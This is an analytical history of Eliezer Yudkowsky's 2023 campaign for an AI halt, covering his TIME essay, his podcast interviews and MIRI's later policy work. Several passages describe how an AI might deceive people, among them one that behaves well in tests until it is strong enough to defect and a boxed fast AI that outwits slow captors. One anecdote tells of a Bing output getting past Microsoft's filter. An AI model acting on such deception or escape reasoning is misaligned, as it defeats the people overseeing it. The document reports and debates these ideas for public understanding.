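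Yudkowsky quoted Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, to show how far companies were from taking the danger seriously. At the Bing launch on 7 February, Nadella had said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance. Yudkowsky wrote that a chief executive wouldn't talk like this in a sane world. Nadella was talking about search engines and probably didn't think he was racing towards anything lethal, but that lack of concern is close to what Yudkowsky was complaining about. The quotation is good evidence that Microsoft enjoyed making a competitor hurry, but weaker evidence of how Nadella would act if he believed the competition might kill his family.

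GPT-4 appears in the essay's most personal passage. On 16 March, Yudkowsky's partner wrote to him that her daughter Nina had lost a tooth the same day she saw GPT-4 "blow away those standardized tests", and that it was all going too fast. He added that insiders were grieving for children who might not grow up. A LessWrong reader objected that this was a conversation between one couple at the extreme end of expert opinion, and that TIME's readers would think the whole field felt this way. The objection seems fair, though another reader answered that the public also didn't realize how many experts took extinction seriously.

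Yudkowsky also wrote several paragraphs about whether AI systems might be conscious, a question he said had no bearing on the danger. He agreed that current systems were probably imitating talk of self-awareness. He thought that after another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, people would no longer be able to say that this was probably the case.

### What he asked for

| | The pause letter | Yudkowsky in TIME |
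|---|---|---|
| Duration | At least six months | Indefinite |
| What stops | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All large training runs and all large clusters of AI chips |
| Who has to stop | All AI labs | Everyone, including governments and militaries |
| Enforcement | The labs themselves, or governments if the labs are slow | International agreements, with military force if necessary |
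| Purpose of the delay | To write shared safety rules | To make superhuman AI safe, perhaps over 30 years or more |

Yudkowsky proposed enforcing the halt by controlling hardware. Governments would cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system and track every GPU sold. They would lower the cap over the years, because researchers keep finding more efficient training methods and a fixed cap would allow increasingly powerful systems.

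Chips are easier to monitor than the laundry detergent in Yudkowsky's Bankless story, but he wants the limit on computing power to fall as training methods improve. If they improve for long enough, the limit will eventually cover machines owned by universities, small businesses and perhaps private individuals, and enforcing it will become far more intrusive. He doesn't say what governments should do then.

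He considered one exception, for AI trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology, with no internet text and no ability to talk or plan. He would have dropped it if it complicated matters. If the United States went first, he wrote, it would have to show China that it was not seeking an advantage, because the AI he wanted to stop would kill everyone in both countries.

The essay is a list of demands rather than a draft treaty. MIRI's researchers later worked out a detailed version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues). Their agreement would stop dangerous advances but keep access to current, safe AI applications, whereas a reader of the TIME essay could reasonably wonder whether ChatGPT would remain available after all the large clusters were shut down. The Future of Life Institute also moved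 towards Yudkowsky's position in October 2025, when it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

One LessWrong reader suggested that a weak measure like the letter's six-month pause, if the world accepted it, might prepare the way for a stronger one. Another agreed with Yudkowsky's essay but planned to sign the letter as well, to build momentum. Yudkowsky answered that people who react sensibly to the danger deserve to hear how bad it is, and should not be told that six months will fix it.

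### From "no political solution" to a political demand

In TIME, Yudkowsky asked for a political solution on a scale with few precedents. Five weeks earlier, Bankless had released an interview in which he said that anyone hoping for a political solution hadn't understood the technical problem.

Yudkowsky already wanted a halt when he spoke to the Bankless hosts, and around 10 February he wrote on Twitter that he would wholeheartedly back a treaty banning large training runs. But he hadn't campaigned for one before the TIME article.

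Yudkowsky explains in the TIME essay that friends had told him how people outside the AI industry tend to react when they first hear about the risk of extinction. They say "maybe we should not build AGI, then". This gave him "a tiny flash of hope", because he thought it was saner than anything he had heard in twenty years of trying to persuade the industry. The chatbots had presumably made such conversations more common, but he doesn't say so or mention ChatGPT in the essay.

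In a note of 31 March, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not expect governments to adopt the proposal and still expected everyone to die. He had spent twenty years trying to create other options because he doubted that this last resort was available. When a LessWrong reader later cited the essay as a stage in MIRI's turn towards policy, Yudkowsky replied that he had earlier been arguing against people who thought policy would solve everything. He wrote that he still didn't think it would be easy, but "There is just nothing else left."

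This mostly reconciles the two positions. A plan can be very unlikely to work and still be the best one left, and by the reasoning of "Death With Dignity" even a small improvement in bad odds is worth having. But on Bankless Yudkowsky had dismissed everyone who hoped for a political solution, not only those who found the idea reassuring, and five weeks later he was asking readers to hope for one.

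The timing may also have a simpler explanation. A LessWrong reader who had spoken to a TIME staff writer said the magazine had asked Yudkowsky to write something. This account is second-hand, but if it is true, an editor's interest in AI partly explains his move to a general audience.

### The airstrike

Two sentences of the essay drew most of the anger. In one, Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a broken moratorium more than a shooting war and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In the other, he called on diplomats to make clear that preventing extinction by AI takes priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies would run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

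Critics described this as a call for violence, and some claimed he wanted to use nuclear weapons. He replied in two notes on Twitter, which LessWrong's copy of the essay includes.

The first note, from 30 March, is about the word "violence". He argued that all law ultimately rests on force. People who break laws go to jail, and an effective treaty may lead to war or to sanctions that starve families. He credited George Orwell and Robert Heinlein with teaching him to state such consequences openly. He also distinguished lawful from unlawful force. People who say they oppose violence don't usually mean that nobody may punch a mugger or collect taxes. Nor can someone who shoots a city councillor over a bad zoning law excuse it by saying the councillor was violent first.

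In the second note, a day later, he denied having proposed nuclear strikes. He meant that countries should destroy a dangerous data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatens nuclear retaliation. He wanted them to announce this well in advance, because he thought uncertainty about what would make other countries fight had helped cause both world wars. If the allies would bomb a Russian cluster, for example, he thought Russia had to know that before building one.

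Yudkowsky was right that the essay did not propose using nuclear weapons first, and anyone who reported that it did had misread it. He was also right that he had addressed governments and not individuals. Describing the essay as a call for violence, without saying by whom, suggests terrorism to most people.

His defence is weaker when he quotes his own sentence about nuclear risk in the second note, because he uses an ellipsis to cut the words that rank preventing AI extinction above preventing a full nuclear exchange. The full sentence still doesn't propose a nuclear attack, but the missing words are much starker than "some risk" and help explain why so many readers were alarmed.

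The comparison with ordinary law enforcement doesn't work for the case Yudkowsky described either, because a country outside the agreement has not broken a promise and bombing it would be an act of war. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that people would describe a call to invade Iraq in 2003 as a call for violence, even though a government would do the invading. In his second note, Yudkowsky conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them and that his proposal was extraordinary. As a precedent, he mentioned Israel's 1981 attack on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor.

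An airstrike on a rogue data center need not lead to a wider war. Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor did not, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. The UN Security Council condemned that attack, so it is hard to cite as an example of lawful force. Yudkowsky's proposal can fairly be described as a treaty among willing states, backed by a threat of preventive war against the rest. He was more honest about that threat in the essay than some of his defenders were afterwards.

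Whether the threat makes sense depends on the numbers. Let *r* be the amount by which a strike lowers the chance that AI kills everyone, *q* the chance that it starts a nuclear war, and *D* the number of people that war would kill. Counting only people alive today, the strike saves lives on average if

r × 8 billion > q × D

Suppose a nuclear war would kill 5 billion people and a strike has a 10% chance of starting one. The right-hand side is then 500 million, so *r* has to be more than 6.25%. Someone could accept this without sharing Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom. But *r* is how much one strike reduces the total risk from AI, and that reduction may be tiny if another country builds a similar cluster the next year. One commenter made this objection, saying he accepted the principle but did not believe bombing foreign clusters would do much for safety.

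Security strategists later took up the idea of attacking AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of sabotage by rivals deters any state from trying to dominate the others through AI. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, so the idea had gained respectable supporters. But the proposal relies on the rivalry that Yudkowsky told states to set aside.

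### Who read it

MIRI later said that the essay was TIME's highest-traffic page for a week, but didn't give the number of visits, so nobody can compare its audience with that of Bankless or Simon Willison's post about Bing. The essay appeared in TIME Ideas, the magazine's section for outside contributors. One LessWrong reader thought this carried less weight than a popular blog, but another noticed that TIME had commissioned an illustration and put the essay among its editor's picks. The day after it came out, a reporter raised it at a White House briefing.

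Other outlets repeated the TIME essay's most striking lines. Bhaimiya's *An AI researcher who has been warning about the technology* reported Yudkowsky's demand for an indefinite worldwide ban and quoted the airstrike sentence in full. It also noted that Bloomberg had called him an "AI Doomer" earlier in March. People who learned of the proposal from such coverage saw even less of the argument for it than TIME's readers had.

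A member of the Effective Altruism Forum sent the essay to four friends who did not work on AI. One found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but took the experts' fears seriously and favoured slowing down drastically. Another also wanted safeguards, but called the essay overwrought and noticed gaps in the argument. Four friends are a very small sample, though a later survey experiment tested the essay on more people. Their reactions fit Yudkowsky's claim that outsiders often respond sensibly, and suggest that some readers saw the need for caution without being convinced that they would die.

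### Critics of the pause and of the halt

The first work cited in the pause letter is a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. On 31 March the paper's listed authors, among them Margaret Mitchell, publicly rejected the letter. They argued that it distracted from harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking other people's data and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted regulation to make those companies transparent and accountable.

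In reply, the letter's supporters could point to its requests for outside audits, watermarks and liability. Yudkowsky's essay is more open to the criticism, because apart from the possible mistreatment of conscious AIs it discusses no harm short of extinction. Those priorities are reasonable if he is right about extinction, but readers who aren't persuaded get nothing from the essay about the problems they can already see. Gebru also shared the essay on LinkedIn, where, according to a LessWrong reader, it drew hundreds of reactions and much attention to the airstrike.

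Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, called the six-month pause a terrible idea. He thought better models would help people in fields such as education and health care. He also argued that only governments could enforce a pause, and that they should not stop technologies they don't understand. The letter had allowed that governments might need to step in, and it would have left GPT-4 and weaker models in use. A six-month delay therefore seems to forgo only modest benefits. Yudkowsky's halt would forgo far more, since it has no end date.

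One commenter on LessWrong put the risk of ruin at about 1% and feared that strict controls would delay life-extending medicine, causing hundreds of millions of avoidable deaths or more. Another replied that 1% of 8 billion is already 80 million people. On those figures, delay would still cause more expected deaths than AI, unless one also counts future generations. Yudkowsky put the risk so high that even a billion deaths from delay would be far fewer than the expected deaths from AI. People therefore disagree about the halt largely because they disagree about how likely ruin is.

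Researchers also disputed Yudkowsky's description of AI systems as "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers". A LessWrong reader objected that scientists had already explained parts of how some neural networks work, and that ignoring this cast doubt on Yudkowsky's willingness to learn from new evidence. Someone replied that people have hardly ever built anything they understand so little. Both points can be true, because scientists can explain parts of a network without being close to knowing what goal it has.

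Others questioned his claim that AI's abilities were far ahead of alignment. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content, although it was more capable. If alignment were falling behind, one might have expected the opposite. Yudkowsky had already addressed this case in *AGI Ruin*, where he argued that a system would behave well in tests until it was strong enough to gain from behaving badly. That may be true, but it means good behaviour can never count against his theory, which makes it difficult to test before it's too late.

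Many researchers never engaged with the essay's argument. A LessWrong commenter reported that the usual reaction at one leading laboratory was that Yudkowsky had come across as an "unhinged lunatic". A blogger who shared most of Yudkowsky's fears said he would have left out the two notorious sentences and kept the demand for a treaty, but he admitted that bluntness might have got the essay mentioned at the White House.

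The economist Tyler Cowen took Yudkowsky's directness as a sign that he was not so intelligent, and suggested rethinking what intelligence is and what it is good for. The same blogger replied that if high intelligence means hiding what you believe, Cowen should consider what this implies about highly intelligent AIs. Neither remark has much bearing on whether a halt would work.

A more useful objection comes from game theory. Several readers called AI development a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other side does. If America stops, China gains by continuing, and if China continues, America would do worse by stopping. Yudkowsky answers that the payoffs are different, because a country that builds superintelligence dies with everyone else and so has no reason to defect.

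This is correct on his assumptions, and the dilemma disappears. But governments act on what they believe. If Chinese leaders think there is a 20% chance that superintelligence kills everyone and an 80% chance that it makes China supreme, they may still be tempted to build it, and American leaders who expect this will be tempted to build it first. For the halt to work, the leaders of both countries would therefore have to accept most of the doom argument and believe that the other side accepted it too.

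## The interviews with Lex Fridman and Dwarkesh Patel

Yudkowsky had thought the Bankless interview would do more harm than good. He told TIME that he had expected to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void", but that people had listened, so he had "doubled down". He went on many more podcasts and gave a TED talk. Lex Fridman released a long interview with him on 30 March 2023, the day after Yudkowsky's essay appeared in TIME, and Dwarkesh Patel released another on 6 April.

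Fridman gave him a much larger audience than Bankless had. According to *The Idiot* (2025), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, Fridman is one of the world's most popular interviewers and has an "anti-journalistic" style. He mostly lets guests talk. *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), a page on the video-summary site Glasp, lists 1.8 million YouTube views for the episode. That count is undated, but it is about six times the Bankless episode's count as of September 2025. The interview lasts 3 hours and 23 minutes, so many of those viewers must have seen only part of it. One LessWrong reader predicted that the interview would bring more newcomers to the forum than either Bankless or the TIME essay.

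It is unclear how many people heard Patel's interview, but Patel was better prepared to argue than Fridman. He had recently interviewed Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Yudkowsky praised a remark from that conversation without remembering that Patel had conducted it. Dwarkesh Podcast's listing, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, describes the episode as four hours in which Patel tried to think of reasons AI might not kill everyone and Yudkowsky explained why Patel was wrong.

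### GPT-4 and what he had expected

Fridman started with GPT-4. Yudkowsky told him that he had expected researchers to need another big discovery, like the transformer (the network design behind the GPT models), before they got something that was clearly a general intelligence. Instead, he said, OpenAI had probably used much the same design as GPT-3 with about twenty times the computing power, and produced something on the threshold of general intelligence. He worried that GPT-5 might be less ambiguously general, and that stopping would become harder once companies had built it into the economy.

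Yudkowsky was franker with Patel, admitting that he had not believed developers would get this far by "stacking more layers", or making the same kind of network bigger. He had been wrong, he said, unless OpenAI had changed GPT-4's design without saying so. He didn't want to keep making the same mistake, so he was "no longer willing to say that GPT-6 does not end the world". He still thought it more likely than not that GPT-5 would not end the world.

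GPT-4 had also stayed near the human level for longer than Yudkowsky had pictured. He blamed a bias, since he had found it easier to imagine an AI with every ability than one with only some. A LessWrong reader took this as a sign that AI was developing more gradually than Yudkowsky had predicted, as Paul Christiano had expected.

Even so, he told Patel, his model of intelligence had changed "very little". Patel saw some hope in AI staying near the human level for a long period, which would give people time to work on alignment. Yudkowsky did not share that hope, and later said the success of simple scaling made matters worse, because the programs were getting simpler while what they learned became harder to read. He said people had understood AlphaZero's goals much better than they understood a language model's.

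Patel compared this to a witch trial in which every result proves guilt. Yudkowsky answered that he would have been far more hopeful if AI had developed from the methods of 2001, when researchers could often tell why a program gave its output. He also mentioned a prediction market he had set up on whether, by 2026, anyone would understand something inside a language model that would have been new to an AI scientist in 2006. Some discoveries could therefore have made him more hopeful, even though good behaviour by a chatbot would not.

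He was pleasantly surprised that AI had taken a strange detour in which the systems were visibly alarming and people were actually alarmed, and he said this might lead to more sensible policy. Coming from such a pessimist, that is good evidence that the chatbots had made people more likely to listen to him.

Yudkowsky told Fridman about a strange exchange with Bing. A parent said their child had eaten green potatoes, and Bing recognized solanine poisoning and said to call an ambulance. The parent couldn't afford one and wrote that the child's death would be God's will. A filter then replaced Bing's answer with a refusal to continue, but the suggested replies for the user included a plea not to give up on the child. If the report is accurate, the model's output had got past Microsoft's filter, with a plea much more sympathetic than the threats that had made Sydney famous.

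### A fast mind in a slow world

Yudkowsky asked Fridman to try a new thought experiment he had been working on, in which aliens who think far more slowly than Fridman have shut him in a box, in a world he would like to change. The listener is in the AI's position, and the aliens represent humanity. People can picture having a lot of time to outwit somebody slow, even though they can't really picture a mind several times cleverer than the mathematician John von Neumann.

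The exchange with Fridman went badly. He kept changing the subject, and Yudkowsky kept bringing him back. One LessWrong reader found it painful and thought Yudkowsky should have offered Fridman a few options to choose from. Another suspected that Fridman didn't see why he should bother to follow.

The story shows what an advantage in speed would allow, but it assumes the prisoner has reason to use it. A listener asked why software with no fixed lifespan would be impatient. The answer is presumably instrumental convergence, since waiting gives the captors time to switch the prisoner off or change its goals. Other LessWrong readers complained that Yudkowsky hadn't properly explained this idea to Fridman's audience, most of whom would never have heard of it. The Lex Fridman Podcast's page for the episode, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, links to *AGI Ruin* among the books and resources mentioned, but that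 post also takes the idea for granted.

Fridman objected mainly to the word "alien". He pointed out that language models learn from text written by people, and suggested that this text contains something deeply human. Yudkowsky called the text only a shadow of humanity. He said that if he went to a distant galaxy and lived among aliens much stupider than himself, he might learn to predict and imitate them without becoming one of them. Fridman asked whether the text might be a "Jungian shadow", and the two made little further progress on the question.

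A viewer who sided with Fridman continued the argument on LessWrong. He thought an army of von Neumanns boxed in by slow humans wouldn't kill everyone, even if they hated factory farming. He also argued that the training data matter more than the training method, because different algorithms for finding the highest point of a function tend to find the same one. Someone replied that these algorithms usually find a nearby peak, which depends on where they start. Two equally good predictors of human text could therefore be very different minds. This shows that an alien mind is possible, but not that training is likely to produce one.

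The page for Fridman's episode lists 52 minutes on how AI might kill people and less than seven on evolution, Yudkowsky's main evidence that training wouldn't give an AI the intended goals. Much of the last 40 minutes is about consciousness, aliens, ego, mortality and love.

### Why he wrote for TIME

Patel recorded his interview the day after the TIME essay came out. He began by asking why Yudkowsky had written it, since governments were unlikely to do what it proposed. Yudkowsky said he had assumed a halt had no popular support until friends told him about the reactions he described in the essay. He said he had no clever political plan, but it seemed undignified not even to say what ought to be done. Nobody in government had given him reason to think they understood the problem, so he was relying on what his friends had told him.

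Patel worried that the essay would look like crying wolf, because GPT-4 wasn't dangerous, and asked why Yudkowsky hadn't waited for GPT-6. Yudkowsky agreed that current systems weren't dangerous, but said that people seemed ready to listen now, and that by the time of GPT-5 companies might have built its predecessors into everything. He also argued that because training methods keep improving, a limit on computing power would gain less time if it were set later, when systems were already stronger.

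He also explained that the halt was meant to allow time to make people more intelligent, until some of them could solve alignment. He considered this the best hope, because he did not expect ordinary researchers to solve it even if they had decades. This was why the TIME essay had considered an exception for AI trained only on biology. He mentioned even less likely approaches, such as scanning a human brain and running it on a computer.

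This partly answers the objection that enforcing the essay's ever lower limit on computing power would become more and more intrusive. Yudkowsky told Patel that governments would eventually have to take people's home GPUs, and perhaps send secret police after underground AI researchers, and that he would rather not live in such a world. He therefore wanted a quick way to end the halt, and five years seemed much more manageable to him than fifteen. TIME's readers saw only the word "indefinite", so they missed this important qualification. But his plan for ending the halt depends on a technology for improving adult intelligence that doesn't exist.

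### Are people a failure of evolution?

Patel thought evolution had done rather well with humans, since there are billions of them and most still want children, even in conditions very unlike those of their ancestors. Yudkowsky replied that people want children rather than copies of their genes. He pointed out that Patel hadn't ordered a gallon jar of his own DNA, though a laboratory could make one.

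Yudkowsky asked Patel to imagine that parents could replace their children's DNA with a sturdier material carrying rewritten information. The children would be healthier, a bit smarter and still similar to their parents. He thought many parents would accept once their friends were doing it, and that evolution would then have produced creatures that abandoned its goal.

Patel said he would accept the offer himself but that most people wouldn't. Since nobody had made the offer yet, he preferred to go by how people behave now. Yudkowsky compared this to arguing that the calendar will never show 2024 because it never has. Patel answered that we have much better reasons to expect a new year than to expect a particular change in human preferences. The exchange ended with Patel saying that they would see when the technology arrived.

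Neither won this part of the argument. Patel was right that people today are weak evidence for a complete break between a training process and its product, but Yudkowsky was right that people haven't yet had the options that would test it. Both accepted that evolution "trained" humans in the relevant sense, an assumption Quintin Pope had attacked earlier that month. Patel's case would have been stronger if he had used Pope's argument.

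Near the end of the interview, Patel argued again that people might survive alongside AI, just as spruce trees have survived alongside intelligent humans for a very long time. Yudkowsky answered that Patel was inventing motives for the AI that happened to give Patel what he wanted. He said an AI that liked old-fashioned life might be just as happy with bacteria, or might preserve humans exactly as they are, including their cancers. Patel conceded that Yudkowsky had the better argument on this point.

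### Asking an AI to do the alignment homework

OpenAI hoped to use AI to help align later AI, and Patel thought this might work because in most fields it is easier to check an answer than to find one. Yudkowsky agreed about proteins, since a laboratory can use crystallography to check a predicted shape. He thought alignment was different because an AI's proposed scheme would work on systems too weak to hurt anyone, then fail on a strong system when nobody could correct it. He added that the effective altruism movement had spent ten years trying to decide whether he or Christiano was right, even though both were human and, he claimed, honest.

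Patel suggested demanding a mathematical proof. Yudkowsky said that anyone who could state the right theorem would already be 99.99% of the way to solving alignment. If people let the AI choose the theorem, they would have to trust its explanation of what the theorem meant.

Patel then brought up Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Oppenheimer was brilliant and had political ideals of his own, yet he did the job the government gave him. Yudkowsky replied that Oppenheimer couldn't have gotten much more of what he wanted by doing anything else, because a bomb can't be designed to destroy the world and hand its designer the moon. An AI asked to design another AI might have such an option. Patel said they were going in circles.

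Yudkowsky's answer about Oppenheimer is convincing, but his example of the dispute with Christiano proves less than he wants. He and Christiano disagree about systems nobody has built, and Patel's point was that concrete designs would be easier to judge. Fridman's viewers had a similar argument about whether an AI that learns from people's approval would learn to tell the truth. One wrote that if someone asks for the cube root of 148,877, only 53 will win approval, because anybody can check it. Another thought Yudkowsky was contradicting himself, since humans who solved alignment on their own would have to check their work too. Somebody answered that human researchers at least aren't trying to deceive each other. How much AI can help with alignment therefore depends on how many of its questions have answers that people can check as easily as a cube root.

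Patel and Yudkowsky came closer to agreement when Patel changed the request and suggested that the AI help people enhance their brains. Yudkowsky thanked him. He had explained earlier that an AI would need to understand biology for that task, but that to work on alignment it would also need to understand AI design, computer security and human psychology, and this knowledge would make it much more dangerous.

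Patel asked why this didn't give humanity at least a 1% chance. Yudkowsky said he might put it above 10% that the route was technically possible, if people went about it in exactly the right way. But he didn't think it likely that governments would stop AI development, or that they would have an exit plan if they did. Even at 50% for each of those steps, a 10% chance at the last one gives

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2.5%

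and his real figures for the first two were presumably far lower. He warned Patel against relying on this kind of multiplication, because one can make almost anything look impossible by dividing it into enough steps. Still, his answer implies that his near-certainty of doom was partly a forecast about politics, a subject on which he had no special expertise and on which his friends had just surprised him.

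### What follows from not knowing

Patel was bothered that Yudkowsky's theory could predict the end of humanity but almost nothing before it. Yudkowsky answered that the path is harder to predict than the destination. He and Christiano had looked hard for a nearer event they disagreed about, and settled on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave this a 16% chance and Christiano 8%. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. Because Yudkowsky's probability was twice Christiano's, the result favours him, but only by one bit, the unit used in "Death With Dignity".

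He then gave Patel an argument that had been missing on Bankless, for thinking survival unlikely before looking at any details. Somebody who knows nothing about a lottery might say that a ticket either wins or loses, so its chance is 50%. The right approach is to be equally unsure about every number, and then the chance is tiny. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to an AI's goals. If there are *N* equally likely goals and people survive under only *k* of them, then

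chance of survival = k / N

and he thinks *k* is a minute part of *N*. On this view, the confident person is the one who says 50%. A LessWrong reader picked this out as a part of the interview they really liked.

Patel replied that developers are not so ignorant, because they know what data they train on and what they reward. Yudkowsky said that humans had turned out quite different from what evolution rewarded. Aliens who had watched 10,000 planets build AI could predict where training leads, but people have seen no such cases. The argument is weak here, because lottery numbers are equally likely by design, whereas training on human text favours some results over others. Yudkowsky needs training to favour them very little, and his evidence for that is again evolution. Patel remained unconvinced, and the episode's listing marks, for listeners short of time, the part where he explains why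 he still thinks doom unlikely.

### The vocabulary of LessWrong

Yudkowsky only partly adapted his language for general listeners. He explained clearly to Patel, without using the term "instrumental convergence", that anything with a goal benefits from power because power helps it get more of what it wants. But he also claimed, relying on a theory of decisions he had invented, that an AI in a box could make a "logical handshake" with a superintelligence. Patel said he couldn't evaluate that claim and moved on.

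He explained the orthogonality thesis only more than two hours into the interview, when Patel quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had written that education improves people's goals as well as their abilities. Yudkowsky answered with a story about aliens who care only about sorting pebbles into correct heaps. Heaps of 7 and 11 are correct, and heaps of 8, 9 and 10 are not. The aliens once thought 21 might be correct, until one of them arranged 21 pebbles in seven columns of three. As they get smarter, they become better at recognizing correct heaps but not kinder. On this view, education improves people because they start with sympathies that it can develop.

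*AGI Ruin* had referred readers who needed this explanation to other sources. Patel hardly needed it, and Yudkowsky said he was still hoping for an interviewer who believed that smart things are automatically nice, so that he could explain on camera why he no longer believed it. Fridman's audience probably included many people who held that belief.

### His own side's verdict

Many people who shared Yudkowsky's concerns were delighted. One was glad to see him on "a real media blitz tour". Another wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that they had learned his views more efficiently from the Patel interview than from his posts, and wanted him to debate people like Tyler Cowen or Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

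The same person thought Yudkowsky needed help with public relations because the public and policymakers have different norms from his usual readers. Someone else proposed training the whole movement in spoken communication, stressing that the aim was not to make anyone slick. A harsher critic argued that every appearance by Yudkowsky hurt the cause because he had no degree, little charisma and a habit of wearing ostentatious hats. The critic pointed out that major news outlets had focused on his unusual taste in clothes. The Bankless hosts, however, had taken him very seriously.

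A LessWrong reader wished Yudkowsky had spent the time on a proper paper, with definitions, references and open peer review, that people could cite and criticize. That seems right for researchers, because in conversation Yudkowsky could answer each objection with a new analogy, and nobody could hold him to a fixed version of the argument. But a paper would have reached very few of the people who watched Fridman, and researchers could already criticize *AGI Ruin*, although it was disorganized.

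Patel asked what good it did to announce that failure was almost certain. Yudkowsky answered that he might be wrong and, as he had said on Bankless, that a listener might think of something he had missed. Patel also reminded him that the head of the leading AI company had credited him with doing more than anyone to speed AI up. Yudkowsky granted that warnings attract people who think anything so dangerous must be powerful and want to build it first. Even if his warnings had left the world with less time, he thought giving them was better than letting everyone "sleepwalk into death".

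His bluntness probably also made him more believable as a person. One of Fridman's viewers pointed out that if Yudkowsky is right, nobody will be left to praise him, and if he is wrong, everybody will know. Another replied that the prediction might not be settled in Yudkowsky's lifetime and had meanwhile brought him influence that ordinary opinions would not have.

Some of Yudkowsky's supporters thought he got better at interviews. One called his 2025 interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times close to ideal for outsiders. Another thought that media preparation had helped him in the first half, but that he was then too disdainful of Klein's suggestion that AI might turn out aligned by default to engage with it much. Many of the newspaper's readers reportedly found his arguments confusing and thought they didn't answer Klein's questions.

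## How the argument reached policymakers and changed MIRI's strategy

On 30 March 2023, the day after Yudkowsky's essay appeared in TIME, Peter Doocy of Fox News brought it up at the White House press briefing. He began with the pause letter, saying that a thousand of the world's smartest people wanted the government to regulate AI, and asked whether it would. According to the White House transcript, the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, principles for AI developers which the administration had released in October 2022. She said officials were working on a common approach to AI's risks and opportunities, and that she had nothing to announce.

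Doocy then told her that an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was predicting that, without an indefinite pause, "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" Jean-Pierre laughed along with the room and remarked on his delivery. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" he asked. She answered that there was a "comprehensive process" in place, a phrase she used five times in the exchange. When he asked whether President Biden worried that AI could become self-aware, she said the administration was taking the matter very seriously but that she didn't want to get ahead of its findings. She thanked Doocy for the drama. The next reporter turned to what they called "a little more serious topic", an American journalist detained in Russia.

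Less than ten months earlier, Yudkowsky had been writing for people who already knew what orthogonality meant, so it was remarkable that his conclusion came up at a White House briefing at all. Doocy gave the conclusion without the reasoning and named neither Yudkowsky nor TIME. He also asked about self-awareness, which Yudkowsky had said was irrelevant to the danger. Jean-Pierre said that the White House had seen the letter, but she didn't say that anyone there had read the essay, and the policy she cited was older than ChatGPT. The laughter may have been at Doocy's deadpan manner as much as at the claim. The exchange is good evidence that the essay had caught a reporter's attention, but it gives almost no reason to think that the essay had influenced the government.

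### A congressman's podcast and a TED talk

Dan Crenshaw, a Republican member of Congress from Texas, interviewed Yudkowsky for an episode of Hold These Truths with Dan Crenshaw (2023), released on 13 July. According to the episode's description, they discussed GPT-4, ways an unconstrained AI might do harm (from blackmail to self-replicating microscopic robots), China's view of AI, and how to build a global coalition to restrain its development.

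They also discussed first steps Congress could take to limit AI's capacity for harm while still allowing promising research. That aim is much milder than shutting down every large cluster of AI chips, and it may be Crenshaw's framing rather than Yudkowsky's. But a legislator who wants to write a bill needs to start with something smaller than a worldwide halt.

Yudkowsky's TED talk was a short speech to a general audience, and it mattered to policy only indirectly. MIRI began recommending it to newcomers ahead of the TIME essay and *AGI Ruin*.

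### What Bourgon told the Senate

MIRI's most direct contact with the Senate came through Malo Bourgon, whom it had announced as its chief executive in October 2023. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was running a private series of nine forums on AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*. The eighth, on 6 December 2023, was about "doomsday scenarios". *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Schumer's office, lists Bourgon, Yoshua Bengio and Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, among the participants. Anthropic and OpenAI also sent people.

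Bourgon wrote that Schumer opened the event by asking those present for their p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. According to Bourgon, Schumer used the term itself while senators and their staff listened and took notes. Schumer's prepared text, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), does not include the question. He could easily have added it when he spoke, and Bourgon had little reason to invent something that so many people could contradict, but Bourgon's account is the only evidence for the story.

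Schumer's prepared text shows that he was familiar with some of the debate. He mentioned the pause letter and asked how many more breakthroughs stood between ChatGPT and superintelligent AI, and whether other countries would slow down if America did. He asked people for their p(doom), but his own was not necessarily high. He said the aim was not to cause panic, and that in most of its applications AI was less inherently dangerous than nuclear power or bioengineering.

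Bourgon had submitted a statement beforehand. As Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, put it, extinction is the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment. He said that existing systems posed no such threat, and that alignment was probably solvable but might take generations of research. He asked for measures that included:

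- a government office that monitors the risks of AI and licenses the development of the most advanced systems;
- tests for dangerous capabilities, which companies would report to the newly announced AI Safety Institute in the Department of Commerce, with power for the institute to stop development in an emergency;
- a registry of advanced AI chips that records where they are, who owns them and what they are used for;
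- an international coalition whose members would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agreed that it was safe, and which would use export controls to keep advanced chips from everyone else.

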